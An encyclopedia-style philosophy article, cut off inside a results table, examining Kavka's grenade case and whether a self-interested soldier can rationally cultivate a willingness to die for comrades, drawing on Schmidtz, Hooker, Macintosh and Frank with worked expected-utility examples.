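# Kavka's grenade case: whether it is rational to cultivate a preference one hopes never to act on

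## The soldier, the grenade and the source of the argument

Kavka's grenade case is an example from the philosophy of practical reason, which asks what makes a choice rational. A soldier begins by caring mainly about himself but can, through the way he lives among his comrades, become someone who would throw himself on a grenade to save them. He expects to gain from the change, because close friendship makes a soldier's life better and grenades that call for such an act are very rare. The example bears on the old question of whether a self-interested person can have good reason to become less self-interested, even when the change might one day lead to his death.

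Gregory Kavka was a moral and political philosopher who died in February 1994, aged forty-six. In their *Introduction* to a volume of essays for him, Jules Coleman and Christopher Morris (1998) sort his work into four overlapping areas: the ethics of war, especially nuclear policy; the general theory of rational choice; the study of Thomas Hobbes; and assorted topics in moral theory, applied ethics and policy. The grenade case draws on at least three of these areas.

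### The case

Suppose a recruit joins a unit for a long posting. He cares about his own safety, comfort and prospects, and values the other men as useful company. He could keep his distance, or he could share what he has, listen to people, do favours without counting them and let friendships form. He foresees that making friends will change him. In a year or so he will want the others to live so strongly that, if a grenade landed among them and only his body could stop the blast, he would rather fall on it than watch them die. He chooses to make friends anyway, for the sake of the friendship. He hopes no such grenade will ever land, and he still hopes so after he has changed, since a man who loves his friends generally wants to stay alive among them.

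A preference is a ranking of one outcome above another that guides what a person chooses. The preference the soldier acquires is narrow. He does not want to die, and he would kick the grenade into a ditch if he could. The preference develops from the way he decides to behave, not from a decision to have it.

Soldiers and drivers both accept risks of death every day. This risk is unusual because the soldier who dies on the grenade chooses to, acting on a preference that he gave himself, while a driver who dies on the road dies through bad luck or somebody's mistake. At the start of the posting, the soldier accepts a small chance that he will later knowingly choose something he would now refuse.

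The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also uses the example of a soldier who jumps on a grenade, but as a difficulty for psychological egoism, the theory that everyone ultimately aims only at their own welfare. That dispute is about the soldier's motive when he jumps. In Kavka's case, he is assumed to jump for his comrades' sake, and the question is whether it was rational for him, earlier, to become someone who would.

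The case raises three questions. Is it rational for the soldier to cultivate the preference? Once he has it and the grenade lands, is it rational for him to fall on the grenade? And if it is rational to cultivate the preference, does that settle whether it is rational to act on it?

Even if it is rational to cultivate a preference, acting on it need not be rational. A patient who accepts a sedative, knowing that he may talk nonsense for an hour, has chosen well, even though what he says makes no sense. Someone could take the same view of the soldier: he was wise to make himself into a person who will, with bad luck, do something foolish. The opposite combination is also possible. A soldier who grows devoted to his comrades in a place where grenades land every week is probably worse off by the standard of his original preferences, but he may still have every reason to fall on a grenade, given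 what he now cares about. The sedative comparison is imperfect, though, since the patient does not reason his way to the nonsense, whereas the soldier acts on something he cares about and would defend.

### Who wrote what

Our source for the grenade case is David Schmidtz's article on whether altruism can be rational, which he later revised. In a note to *Reasons for Altruism*, Schmidtz (1993) credits Kavka with observing that it might be "prospectively rational" to act in a way that leads one to prefer falling on grenades when nothing else would save one's comrades. Schmidtz adds that developing this preference is extremely unlikely to result in actually falling on a grenade, and much more likely to make possible the rewards of loving one's comrades in that way. He cites pages 307 to 310 of Kavka's chapter "The Reconciliation Project" in Copp and Zimmerman's collection *Morality, Reason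 and Truth*, which Schmidtz dates to 1984 and at least one bookseller dates to June 1985.

In the 2008 version of *Reasons for Altruism*, Schmidtz cites the same four pages for the weaker claim that a person may rationally run some risk of dying when choosing a sure death would be irrational. The grenade is still in the text, but Schmidtz now raises it in his own voice. He also speaks for himself when he moves from risks in general to the particular risk of coming to care deeply about someone.

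These two reports leave open whether Kavka himself wrote about a grenade. The soldier may be Kavka's example, which Schmidtz later stopped crediting to him, or Schmidtz may have added the soldier in 1993 to illustrate an abstract point. Either way, Schmidtz credits Kavka with the contrast between risking death and accepting certain death, and the 1993 note is fair evidence that Kavka applied it to acquiring preferences. It is safer to attribute the grenade to Schmidtz's report than to Kavka's own writing.

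### What Kavka was trying to reconcile

Kavka's "The Reconciliation Project" examines how far morality and self-interest recommend the same conduct. In many cases the two are easy to reconcile. An honest shopkeeper keeps her customers, a farmer who helps with his neighbour's harvest gets help with his own, and thieves risk prison.

In *On Silviya Lechner*, a reply to critics of her own book on Hobbes, Silviya Lechner describes Kavka's interpretation of Hobbes as having two levels: rules justify particular acts, and the agent's own interest justifies the rules. Self-interest can then justify even an act that is bad for the agent, as long as living by the rule benefits the agent overall. The grenade case is similar, with a preference in place of the rule. The soldier's interest supports having the preference, and the preference supports falling on the grenade.

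Duties that may require someone to die are the hardest to reconcile with self-interest. The usual reconciliations all rely on later benefits, whether reputation, returned favours or a clear conscience, and a dead soldier receives none of these, however large they are. If a self-interested defence of the duty exists, the soldier must benefit before the grenade arrives. Kavka's point about risk allows for this. The soldier enjoys his friendships for as long as he serves, and in exchange he accepts a small chance of dying, as people regularly do for benefits as minor as dinner across town.

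This defence does not cover every duty to die. If a commander asks a soldier to go on a mission that nobody will survive, the soldier faces certain death from the outset, and Kavka's point gives him no self-interested reason to go. Schmidtz similarly writes that it would be irrational for people who start from self-regarding ends to nurture commitments that lead to self-sacrifice as a matter of course.

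The argument also cannot persuade everyone. Schmidtz quotes a remark of Kavka's (p. 307) about an immoralist who gloats that morality does not benefit him because its satisfactions are not for him. Kavka likens this to "the pathetic boast of a deaf person" who saves money by not buying opera records. The comparison works well as a reply to the gloating, because the immoralist is describing a loss as a saving. But it gives someone incapable of caring about others no reason to try, just as it gives the deaf person no reason to start buying records. Schmidtz accepts the same limit on his own argument, holding that reasons for altruism can be real without being reasons for everyone. So the recruit in the case must be capable of coming to love his comrades, even if he does not love them yet.

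### The terms of the argument

A plain preference shows in what a person chooses, as when someone who prefers tea to coffee takes tea when offered both. An intrinsic preference is a preference for something for its own sake. Suppose two people walk every morning, one for the exercise and one because she likes walking. If both took a pill that did everything exercise does, only the second would keep walking. The recruit at first wants his comrades alive because they guard his flank. That gives him no reason to die for them, because their protection is no use to him once he is dead. The preference could lead him onto the grenade only once he wants them alive for their own sake.

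His selfish reasons for cultivating the preference do not matter here. Schmidtz compares this to cultivating a liking for vegetables out of concern for one's health. If the effort succeeds, the liking is real, even though it began as a health measure. Schmidtz likewise argues that whether an act is altruistic depends on the motive the person acts from, not on why he acquired that motive.

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way when the occasion arises, whether or not one prefers to. A man who always locks his front door behind him may lock it even when he means to step straight back inside. An army could, in principle, drill soldiers to drop on grenades by reflex. A soldier trained this way would have the disposition without the preference, and might be appalled at what he was doing. The recruit, by contrast, wants to drop on the grenade by the time it lands.

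Instrumental rationality is the view that a choice is rational when it best serves the agent's preferences. If someone wants to catch the eight o'clock train and walking is too slow, it is rational for her to take a taxi, but the view sets no standard for whether she should want to catch the train. It also does not require selfishness. Schmidtz distinguishes preferences *of* oneself from preferences *regarding* oneself. An instrumentally rational person serves her own preferences, which may be self-regarding (about her own welfare) or other-regarding (about someone else's). He cites David Hume's remark that one could prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. The instrumental view does not rule out that preference, or a preference for one's comrades' lives over one's own.

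Schmidtz calls the view static because he thinks it makes no provision for choosing rationally among ends. If we add that people's preferences change in response to their choices, the view may explain how the recruit comes to care about his comrades. It still does not determine whether he should judge that change by what he wants now or by what he will want afterwards.

Expected utility extends instrumental rationality to cases where the agent does not know how things will turn out. "Utility" is a number for how highly the agent ranks an outcome. To find the expected utility of an option, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

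EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 30 per cent. Carrying it is a nuisance but keeps her dry, so she gives that option a utility of 6 whatever the weather. Going without is worth 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains, so its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. This is higher than 6, so she should leave the umbrella at home. If rain were certain, going without would be worth 0, and she should take the umbrella. Kavka's contrast between risking death and accepting it for certain has the same form, with a far worse outcome and a far smaller probability.

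### "Prospectively rational"

Another article of the same year, Duncan Macintosh's *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences* (1993), also uses Schmidtz's phrase for the soldier's new preference, and defines it. Macintosh calls new values prospectively rational when adopting them would "maximize on the originals", meaning that it would best serve the preferences the agent already has. His example is someone who wants as many marbles as possible and will get five only by coming to hate marbles. Hating marbles is prospectively rational for this person because it best serves the original wish for them.

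Schmidtz may have meant something slightly different. In the 2008 version he describes a "prospective policy" as one that is advantageous "in a long-run probabilistic sense", which emphasizes the odds, while Macintosh emphasizes which preferences are used to judge the policy. The marble case shows that the two issues are separable, since the five marbles are guaranteed and chance plays no part. Both matter in the soldier's case, where the odds have to be good as judged by the mostly self-regarding preferences he has at the start of the posting.

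Macintosh's definition is the more exact of the two, and it is modest. If a preference is prospectively rational, that does not imply that the soldier should act on it when the grenade is at his feet. Whether his preference meets even this standard depends on how unlikely the grenade is and how much comradeship is worth to a man who does not yet feel it.

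## The argument from risk, step by step

Schmidtz gives the argument in a few sentences of prose. As a list of premises and a conclusion, it runs:

1. Caring deeply about his comrades will make the soldier's life better, judged by what he wants now.
2. He gets these benefits only if the concern is real, and a real concern this deep includes a willingness to die for his comrades when nothing else would save them.
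3. An occasion that calls for his death is very unlikely to arise.
4. No safer preference would serve him as well.
5. Adopting the concern is therefore prospectively rational.

The improbability of the grenade matters because Kavka distinguishes risking death from accepting certain death. But "very unlikely" is too vague. A 1 in 1,000 chance of death is very small, yet it would still be foolish to take that risk for a better bunk. The argument works only if the fatal occasion is unlikely enough relative to the benefit.

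Schmidtz holds that the concern must be real because people cultivate new preferences to have more to live for, and they fail in this if the preferences never become ends in themselves. Hooker (1986), in *Why Should I Be Moral?*, shows how a real concern can later work against the person who has it. A prisoner who faces life in a cell with two people he does not care about asks the prison psychologists to make him care, because his days will be more pleasant if he does. The treatment works, and for twenty years he is better off. Then he gets a chance to escape, but only by doing something that would greatly harm the other two. Hooker expects the prisoner's concern to still incline him against escaping. The soldier is in a similar position, but with his life at stake instead of his freedom.

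### The ranking before and after

Three outcomes matter to the argument: no grenade lands, one lands and the soldier saves himself while his comrades die, or one lands and he dies saving them. The table ranks them from best to worst for the recruit, for the same man once he loves his comrades, and for a glory-seeker, who has come to want a heroic death.

| Rank | Before | After | Glory-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
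| Best | No grenade | No grenade | Grenade, he dies saving them |
| Middle | Grenade, he lives | Grenade, he dies saving them | No grenade |
| Worst | Grenade, he dies saving them | Grenade, he lives | Grenade, he lives |

Friendship reverses the order of the lower two outcomes but leaves "no grenade" at the top. Once a grenade has landed, those two outcomes are the only ones left. The soldier can therefore prefer dying to letting the others die and still hope never to face that choice. Preferences between two evils generally work this way. A patient with gangrene would rather lose his leg than his life, but would much rather not have gangrene. Schmidtz writes that a person with such concerns has no intention of actually dying for his comrades or children, though with bad luck he may find that he prefers to die for them.

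The change also gives the soldier more to fear from a grenade. As a recruit, he could run from it, and if he escaped he would lose only some useful companions. Once he loves the others, he has no good way out, because either he dies or they do. He therefore has more reason than before to check the wire at night.

When a grenade lands, the glory-seeker does exactly what the devoted soldier does, but at other times he volunteers for the sentry post where attacks are likely and is disappointed by a quiet year. A recruit who wants a long life would be making a terrible mistake if he became a glory-seeker, because he would later have a reason to look for situations that would kill him. The argument from risk depends on the soldier still preferring, above all, that no grenade lands.

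The recruit, the devoted soldier and the glory-seeker all have rankings that pass the usual formal tests of rationality. Morris and Ripstein, in *Practical Reason and Preference*, describe the traditional theory of rational choice as requiring that an agent's ends form a complete and transitive ranking. A ranking is complete if it covers every pair of outcomes, and transitive if, whenever it places A above B and B above C, it also places A above C.

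An objector might still think the soldier's new preference is alien to him and conflicts with everything else he wants. MacIntosh (1992), in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, answers a similar worry about agents who adopt preferences because having them is useful. He argues that such an agent replaces one coherent ranking with another, rather than ranking each of two things above the other, and afterwards acts on what he prefers on balance. A real soldier might well be terrified and torn, but he would be torn between things he cares about, as anyone is in a hard choice.

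### An invented example

The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose the recruit can expect to live another 50 years. He values the friendships he would form during his posting as much as one extra year of life, in the sense that he would give up a year to have them. The chance that an occasion will arise on which he dies for his comrades is 1 in 1,000 over the whole posting. Write *b* for the benefit, *L* for the loss if he dies and *p* for the probability:

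Expected loss = *p* × *L* = 0.001 × 50 = 0.05 years

Net gain = *b* − *pL* = 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 years

He gives up about 18 days of expected life for something he values as much as a year of life. The bargain breaks even when *pL* equals *b*, so the highest chance of death he should accept is *b*/*L* = 1/50, or 2 per cent, which is twenty times his actual risk.

If the fatal occasion were certain, the same formula would give 1 − 50 = −49 years, which nobody who wanted a long life would accept. The two cases Kavka contrasts, a risk of death and a certain death, therefore differ only in *p*.

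By the time the grenade lands, the soldier has already had the friendships, and he keeps what they gave him whether he falls on the grenade or runs. The recruit's preferences favour running, because falling would lose him 50 years of life and gain him nothing more. But the soldier no longer has those preferences, so this does not settle what he should do.

The example ignores the possibility that the soldier dies early in the posting, in which case he may miss most of the friendship too. This hardly affects the result, because even if he received no benefit whenever the fatal occasion arose, the net gain would fall only from 0.95 to 0.949. The example also assumes that he would survive by running. If half of those who ran would die anyway, he would lose 25 years on average by falling on the grenade, and the expected loss would be 0.025.

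The period the probability covers matters much more. A risk of 1 in 1,000 per month adds up to about 2.4 per cent over two years, which is past the break-even point. A recruit who hears that such deaths are rare needs to ask how rare they are over his whole posting.

The year's benefit must also be net of other drawbacks. Hooker points out that caring about people brings distress when they suffer and one cannot help them. A soldier is far more likely to lose a friend to a shell or a fever than to face the choice over a grenade, so grief may be the larger drawback of friendship in war. Hooker also mentions transition costs, such as the effort of becoming benevolent, which could outweigh the benefit for someone who finds the change very hard. If grief and effort together cancel half the value of a friendship that would otherwise be worth a year to the recruit, the net benefit is half a year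 and the break-even chance falls to 1 per cent.

Someone might object to counting the soldier's death as a loss, since he will want to fall on the grenade when the time comes. On one theory of welfare, a person's life goes well to the extent that his desires are fulfilled, and the soldier's strongest desire would be fulfilled. Hooker rejects this use of the theory. If I most want to relieve another person's pain, and doing so leaves me in intense pain every day for the rest of my life, it is not plausible that I have done what is best for myself. The objection also wrongly relies on the desires the recruit would have after becoming the soldier. He is still deciding whether to become that soldier, and by his present standard a death on a grenade is a loss of 50 years.

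Schmidtz imagines an observer who sees what someone has lost through his commitments and decides not to form similar ones. A recruit who has just watched a man die on a grenade would naturally react the same way. But if he had already allowed for a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a death, seeing one gives him reason to avoid the commitment only if it shows that such a death is more likely or worse than he thought.

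### A concern that stops short of death

The recruit may have a better option than keeping his distance or becoming willing to die. He could become fond enough of the others to enjoy their company, share his food and sit up with them when they are ill, but not fond enough to fall on a grenade for them. In the example, this weaker concern carries no risk, so it is the better choice if it is worth more than 0.95 of a year to him.

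The deeper concern has to be worth at least 0.05 of a year, or about 18 days of life, more to him than the weaker one. That is a small amount for the difference, over an entire posting, between having friends he would die for and having friends he would not. At a risk of 1 per cent, the difference would have to be worth half a year, and it is much less obvious that it is. The claim that no safer preference would serve him as well is therefore easiest to defend when the risk is lowest.

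Even at the lower risk, the objection has serious philosophical support. Hooker asks whether a person does better with moral desires so strong that they always override self-interest, or with weaker ones that sometimes give way. The stronger desires may bring more pleasure, but they lead to more acts that are bad for the agent. Following the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, Hooker concludes that for most people the extra pleasure would not make up for the extra losses.

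Hooker, though, is discussing desires that often conflict with self-interest, such as the desire to keep one's agreements. A man who never breaks an agreement will act against his own interests many times in an ordinary life. The soldier's willingness to die affects how he acts only if his death becomes the only way to save the others, and in the example there is a 99.9 per cent chance that this never happens. Dying would harm him far more than keeping a promise, but his expected loss is still only 18 days. Hooker's conclusion about promises therefore can't be applied to the soldier without a separate comparison of the expected harms and benefits.

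In a cleverer version of the objection, the soldier would love his comrades as deeply as anyone could, but the love would switch off whenever acting on it meant death. Hooker considers this possibility for strong desires in general, using the example of Catherine, a student with a passion for lectures outside her own subject. The passion enriches her free time, but she attends so many lectures that she sometimes becomes overtired and ill. She would be better off still if the passion switched off whenever another lecture would do her more harm than good. Hooker answers that most people cannot adjust all their desires so finely, and he quotes J. L. Mackie's remark that dispositions "cannot be switched on and off" to suit calculations about particular occasions.

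Hooker presents this plausible claim about people as an empirical assumption. It is more convincing for Catherine than for the soldier. She would need her passion to switch off on many evenings, after a fresh calculation each time, while the soldier needs only one exception that he can recognise at once. Many people seem to have such limits. A man may do almost anything for his brother and still refuse to give him a kidney. Hooker's assumption does rule out a soldier who can choose whatever limit suits him and be sure that it will hold, with no effect on the rest of the friendship.

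Swann (2014) describes experiments on identity fusion, a very strong sense of oneness with a group. In one experiment, weakly fused people endorsed self-sacrifice more readily when it would save more lives, while strongly fused people ignored the number of lives saved. Swann interprets this to mean that strongly fused people's emotional engagement with the group overrides their desire for self-preservation. If so, a soldier with the strongest kind of bond would probably not stop at the last moment to consider the danger to his own life, and it would be hard to find a love that strong that excluded dying for one's comrades.

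The experiment gives less support to the claim that a weaker concern would serve the soldier worse. People's endorsements are a poor guide to what they would do with a grenade at their feet. The experiment also compares different people, which leaves open whether any one of them could have formed a strong bond with a limit. The weakly fused participants had some attachment to their group, and the result does not show that their lives were poorer for having less.

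The recruit could make the concern narrower as well as weaker. MacIntosh recommends this for someone who adopts a preference for retaliating in order to deter attackers. Some attackers would strike regardless of any threat, so a willingness to retaliate against them has no deterrent benefit. The agent should therefore come to prefer retaliating only against those the threat could have deterred. In general, someone who adopts a preference for its benefits should avoid any part of it that adds drawbacks but no benefits.

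The soldier can most obviously do this by limiting the number of people he would die for. If each of them adds 1 in 10,000 to his chance of dying (again an invented figure), ten friends give the 1 in 1,000 of the original example. If he were willing to die for any of the 200 men in his company, the risk would be about 2 per cent, enough to cancel the whole benefit of a year. Caring about 200 men might benefit him more than caring about ten, but probably not twenty times more. Schmidtz holds that people have a limited capacity for genuine concern, and that trying to care about everyone would impoverish their lives. Hooker similarly concludes that self-interest favours concern for a fairly small number of people. The example requires only that the soldier love his own section, which fits these limits.

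Narrowing the concern in this way is realistic because friendship is already selective. Other exceptions would be harder to keep. A soldier might try to become willing to die only for those who would die for him, or only when at least three lives were at stake, but people's love for one another does not usually depend on how many lives are at stake. He can choose whom to eat with and whose troubles to listen to, but he has much less control over the exact content of the attachment that follows.

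So the claim that no safer preference would serve as well is probably true of some soldiers and false of others, and in their case it is the premise most open to doubt. A soldier who would be nearly as happy with pleasant, limited friendships should settle for those. Schmidtz also writes of people who would die for their children, and the claim is more likely to be true of parents. Few parents could love a child only up to the point of serious danger to themselves.

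### When caring raises the risk

The 1 in 1,000 figure depends partly on the soldier, though the example treats it as a fact about the war. Someone who loves his comrades may turn down a safe job at headquarters to stay with them, sign on for another tour because they have, take a sick friend's place on patrol, or go back under fire for a wounded man. Each of these acts could get him killed, though few involve a grenade.

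Suppose they raise his chance of dying to 3 per cent. The expected loss is then 0.03 × 50 = 1.5 years, and the net result is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 years. By the recruit's standard, the concern is no longer worth having, even though the enemy throws no more grenades than before.

The recruit therefore needs to estimate the extra chance of death he will face *if he comes to care* about his comrades, including from dangers he will later choose to face because he cares. This is hard to estimate because the soldier who later decides whether to take the headquarters job will give his comrades' lives a weight that the recruit does not. A recruit who says "I will make friends, but I will stay out of dangerous posts" is predicting the behaviour of someone whose priorities differ from his own.

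This problem is worse than the glory-seeker's in one respect, because it affects soldiers who have no wish to die. The devoted soldier still ranks "no grenade" first. He goes to the dangerous post because his friends are there, and he would be glad if the whole section moved somewhere safe. So he can hope never to face the fatal choice and still do things that make it more likely.

The recruit can reduce the danger somewhat by choosing where to form attachments. Friendships in a supply depot will tend to keep him there. At the front, the benefit may grow along with the danger, since soldiers in constant danger may value one another more. If friendship there were worth three years to him instead of one, he could accept a risk of up to 6 per cent. But the benefit has to grow at least as fast as the danger, and nothing guarantees that it will. Schmidtz allows that when survival is urgent, people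 may reasonably feel unable to spare concern for others.

### If death is infinitely bad

A recruit might regard his death as infinitely bad. In that case, a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying is infinitely bad too, as is a 1 in a billion chance, and no friendship could make up for either.

The usual reply is that almost nobody lives as if death were infinitely bad. People drive to see their friends, and they would not if they gave infinite weight to the small chance of a crash. Some everyday risks are at least as large as the soldier's. In the safest countries, about 2 people in every 100,000 die on the roads each year, so someone who lives there for 80 years has about a 1.6 in 1,000 chance of dying this way. A recruit who refuses friendship because death is infinitely bad, but travels by road for convenience, is applying his principle inconsistently.

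Even if he replies that everyone who drives is irrational, treating death as infinitely bad would not help him decide. A soldier who keeps his distance from his comrades can still die of a shell, an infection or a fall, so that option also carries an infinite expected loss. Since both options are infinitely bad, their expected utilities give him no reason to prefer either. He would need a further rule, such as always choosing the smaller chance of death, but that rule would forbid him to cross the road for a newspaper.

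Standard expected-utility theory excludes infinite disvalue by an assumption called continuity. If someone ranks three outcomes as best, middle and worst, the theory assumes that they would prefer a gamble between the best and the worst to the middle one for certain, provided the chance of the worst is small enough. For the recruit, the best outcome is a long life with close friends, the middle one is a long life without them, and the worst is an early death. Kavka's point about risk presupposes that the recruit's ranking satisfies this assumption. Continuity does not specify how small the chance of the worst outcome must be, and a person who greatly fears death will accept only a very small one.

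In a more moderate version of the worry, the recruit may think it especially horrible to choose his own death after years of wanting nothing more than to get home. He could reasonably count this as worse than losing the same 50 years in an accident. With a benefit of 1 year and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying on the grenade, he breaks even when that death is as bad as losing 1,000 years. It would therefore still be rational for him to make friends if he counted the death as almost twenty times as bad as losing the rest of his life in the ordinary way.

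### Soldiers who dislike risk

So far the calculation has treated every year of life as worth the same. But many people would choose 26 years for certain over an even chance of 51 years or 1 year, although the average is the same. Economists call this risk aversion, and usually represent it by letting each extra year add less utility than the one before.

To see what difference this makes, suppose the recruit has 50 years if he keeps his distance. If he makes friends, he has the equivalent of 51 years when no fatal occasion arises, and of 1 year when one does, because he has had the friendship but loses everything else. The table gives the highest chance of death he should accept under four invented utility functions. The last column shows how cautious each function is by giving the number of certain years he would find exactly as good as an even chance of 51 years or 1 year.

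| Utility of *x* years | Highest acceptable chance of death | Certain years as good as the even chance |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | 2% | 26 |
| √*x* | 1.15% | 16.6 |
| log *x* | 0.5% | 7.1 |
| −1/*x* | 0.04% | 2.0 |

At a risk of 0.1 per cent, the recruit should make friends under the first three functions and keep his distance under the last. But someone with the last function would accept a guaranteed two years or so of life in place of an even chance of 51 years or 1 year, and few people are that cautious. Ordinary risk aversion lowers the acceptable chance of death by a half or three-quarters, which matters a great deal if a soldier's risk is 1 per cent but very little if it is 0.1 per cent.

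Some theorists instead represent caution by allowing a rational agent to give the worst outcome more weight than its probability. A recruit who treated 1 in 1,000 as if it were 1 in 100 would count an expected loss of half a year and still gain overall. He would have to multiply the probability by more than twenty before the loss outweighed the benefit of friendship.

Maximin is the extreme form of this approach, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Hooker discusses it as a rule for people who do not know the probabilities, and finds it more attractive for resources such as money than for utility. Each extra pound usually matters less to someone who already has many, so it can make sense to protect the first few. Utility already accounts for this, so a unit of it is worth the same however much one has. Maximin would not clearly favour keeping one's distance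 anyway, since the worst outcome of that option is also to die early, and without friends.

The recruit will not actually know that his chance of a fatal occasion is 1 in 1,000. Hooker observes that most choices fall somewhere between known probabilities and complete ignorance, and tentatively suggests multiplying each expected value by the reliability of the information behind it. In his example, two bets would each pay 100. One tip puts the chance of winning at 80 per cent and is 30 per cent reliable, so that bet scores 24. The other puts it at 60 per cent and is 90 per cent reliable, so that bet scores 54. This method may be sensible for possible gains, but it goes wrong for possible losses, because it gives a danger less weight when less is known about it. If the recruit's information about grenades were only 30 per cent reliable, the method would cut his expected loss from 0.05 to 0.015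 years.

He would do better to average over the figures he thinks possible. If he thinks risks of 0.1 per cent and 1 per cent are equally likely, the average is 0.55 per cent, the expected loss is 0.275 years and the net gain is 0.725 years. If he thinks 0.1 per cent and 5 per cent are equally likely, the average is 2.55 per cent and he should keep his distance. In either case he needs only good reason to think that the average is below his break-even point, not a precise figure.

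The recruit also has a reason to distrust his own estimate. Hooker notes that people tend to care more about the near future than the distant future, which can lead them to underestimate the chance of later losses. Hooker is discussing people who expect to get away with wrongdoing, but the point applies equally to a lonely recruit in his first week, who can have company tonight and will face the grenade, if he ever does, a year from now.

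## What the concern brings, and whether pretending would do

The calculations so far valued the soldier's friendships at a year of life. Part of that value may come from his own life being fuller when other people matter to him. Part may come from how his comrades treat him, since people do more, and risk more, for someone they believe would do the same for them. But comrades can respond only to what they believe about him. If he could make them believe in a devotion he did not feel, he might have their trust and protection without ever having to die for them.

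### More to live for

People usually think of a person's concern for himself as fixed. Schmidtz thinks that it rises and falls, partly in response to what the person chooses, and that it needs upkeep. His case for caring about others rests on this. In steps, it runs:

1. What a person cares about is what he has to live for.
2. People reflect on their lives, and someone who finds nothing that he is surviving *for* will tend to lose some of his commitment to surviving.
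3. Caring about further things gives him reasons to survive, because he has to be alive to pursue them.
4. Further things do this only if he values them for themselves.
5. For most people, purely self-regarding concerns would not give them as much to live for as caring about others does.
6. Most people therefore have a self-regarding reason to come to care about others.

Step 4 is needed because a recruit who values his comrades only as guards doesn't get a reason to stay alive from them. But if he wants his friend Tom to get home and open a bicycle shop, for Tom's sake, he has one more reason to get through the winter.

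Step 2 is a psychological claim that probably doesn't hold for everyone, since many people want to go on living without being able to say what for. But a weaker version would be enough for the recruit. Even if nothing could shake his wish to survive, he may want something to interest him during the many dull days of a long posting.

Schmidtz grants that a person who wants more things can be disappointed more often. He also grants that someone with a greater potential for happiness may find it harder to reach the maximum, but he denies that this is a reason to keep the potential small. That seems right for a person with a fair chance of satisfying the new wants, but less clearly right for a soldier who now wants ten particular men to survive a war, because whether he gains depends on how many of them do.

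Schmidtz observes that it can be healthy to cultivate preferences that compete with health, because they give people a use for their health. A mother who loses sleep over her children also has a reason to look after her heart. The soldier's devotion is an extreme case because it would one day give him a reason to die, though that day will probably never come. Nearly every day, it gives him a reason to keep himself alive and well.

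Schmidtz accepts that his argument does not apply to everyone. Some people, perhaps sociopaths, may have no reasons of this kind. Others can build ambitious and fulfilling lives without caring about anyone else. A recruit who spends every free hour composing music may already have plenty to live for. Schmidtz thinks caring about others would still be reasonable for such a person, but not the only reasonable option. He also imagines telling Thrasymachus, the champion of injustice in Plato's *Republic*, that his life is poorer for his lack of concern. Thrasymachus would laugh, because the goals he lacks mean nothing to him.

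Evil commitments can give life a point too. Schmidtz mentions people who vandalise things to have something to do, and people who go to war to have something to live for. Even love of one's comrades can lead to evil. In *Deviant Cohesion and Unauthorized Atrocities*, Brzezinski studied American soldiers in Vietnam who mutilated enemy corpses, which they did remarkably often although military policy forbade it. Most did it to avenge enemy atrocities or the deaths of comrades, and bonds within the unit influenced who took part. Schmidtz's argument gives the recruit a reason to expect that devotion will benefit him, but it doesn't guarantee that his devotion will benefit anyone else.

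### Why comrades would trust a feeling

Schmidtz also points out that people get much of what they want from life because they matter to others. In an infantry section, for example, a man may live only because somebody came back for him. The economist Robert Frank, in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), explains why real feeling might earn such treatment when a promise would not.

He starts from what he calls the commitment problem. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* illustrates it with a story from another economist, Thomas Schelling. A kidnapper loses his nerve and wants to free his victim, but fears the man will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise to keep quiet, but both know that once he is free he will have no reason to keep the promise, so the kidnapper cannot safely release him. The victim would be better off if he could not bear to break his word and the kidnapper could see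 this.

Frank proposes that emotions can solve such problems. According to Collins's summary in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (2012), guilt can keep a person from cheating when cold calculation favours it, and anger can drive him to punish a cheat even when he loses more than he gains by doing so. Devotion to comrades could work similarly, by making a soldier want to go back for a wounded man he loves. A soldier who cares only about himself can promise to go back, but once the man is lying in the open, he has every reason to stay where he is.

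This benefits the devoted soldier only if other people can tell, better than by guessing, who has the feeling. Faking it must also be difficult or require some sacrifice, because if anyone could imitate devotion perfectly without either, comrades would have no reason to treat the signs of it as evidence. Frank looks partly to signs that people control poorly, such as a blush or a change in the voice, and partly to conduct over time. Someone who is honest only by calculation has to resist many small, immediate temptations, and most people are bad at that, so a long good record is some evidence of real feeling.

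The signs can be useful without being perfect. A few pretenders can do well in a mostly sincere group, because checking takes effort. Suppose a devoted partner is worth 4 to a soldier, a pretender is worth 0, and the effort of finding out who is devoted subtracts 1. A soldier who checks ends up with 4 − 1 = 3. A soldier who picks blindly gets, on average, 4 times the proportion of devoted men. If 90 per cent are devoted, that is 3.6, which is more than he would get by checking. Checking is better only if fewer than 75 per cent are devoted.

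Frank's theory mainly explains why people have such emotions, but the recruit can also use it to predict what will happen if he becomes devoted to his comrades. If they can tell that he is devoted, they will trust him. But others may also take advantage of him. An officer who can see that he would never abandon the others may send him on the worst jobs, and a lazy comrade may drink his water.

### How well people read one another

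Frank tested whether strangers can detect cooperators in an experiment with Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, published in 1993. They put 99 strangers into groups of three and let them talk for half an hour. Each person then played a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two, choosing to cooperate or defect, and predicted what each would do. Two cooperators received $2 each and two defectors $1 each. If only one cooperated, the defector received $3 and the cooperator nothing. Defecting therefore paid a dollar more whatever the other player did.

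The participants knew during the conversation that the game was coming, so anyone who meant to defect had a reason to seem trustworthy. Even so, the participants' 198 predictions were more accurate than chance. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) checked this result in *We can see inside*. They ran three new experiments, reanalysed one that Jeannette Brosig published in 2002, and pooled all four with the 1993 experiment and another from 2012. The six experiments had about 700 participants.

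They measured accuracy with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a player predicts cooperation from someone who cooperates, divided by the odds that he predicts it from someone who defects. A ratio of 1 means the predictions are no better than chance. The last column gives the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well.

| Experiment | Participants | Conversation before the game | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
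|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig | 143 | 10 minutes, in pairs | 2.58 | 1.67 to 4.00 |
| First new experiment | 60 | 25 minutes, in threes or fours | 0.90 | 0.47 to 1.73 |
| Second new experiment | 84 | 30 minutes, in threes | 2.19 | 1.03 to 4.64 |
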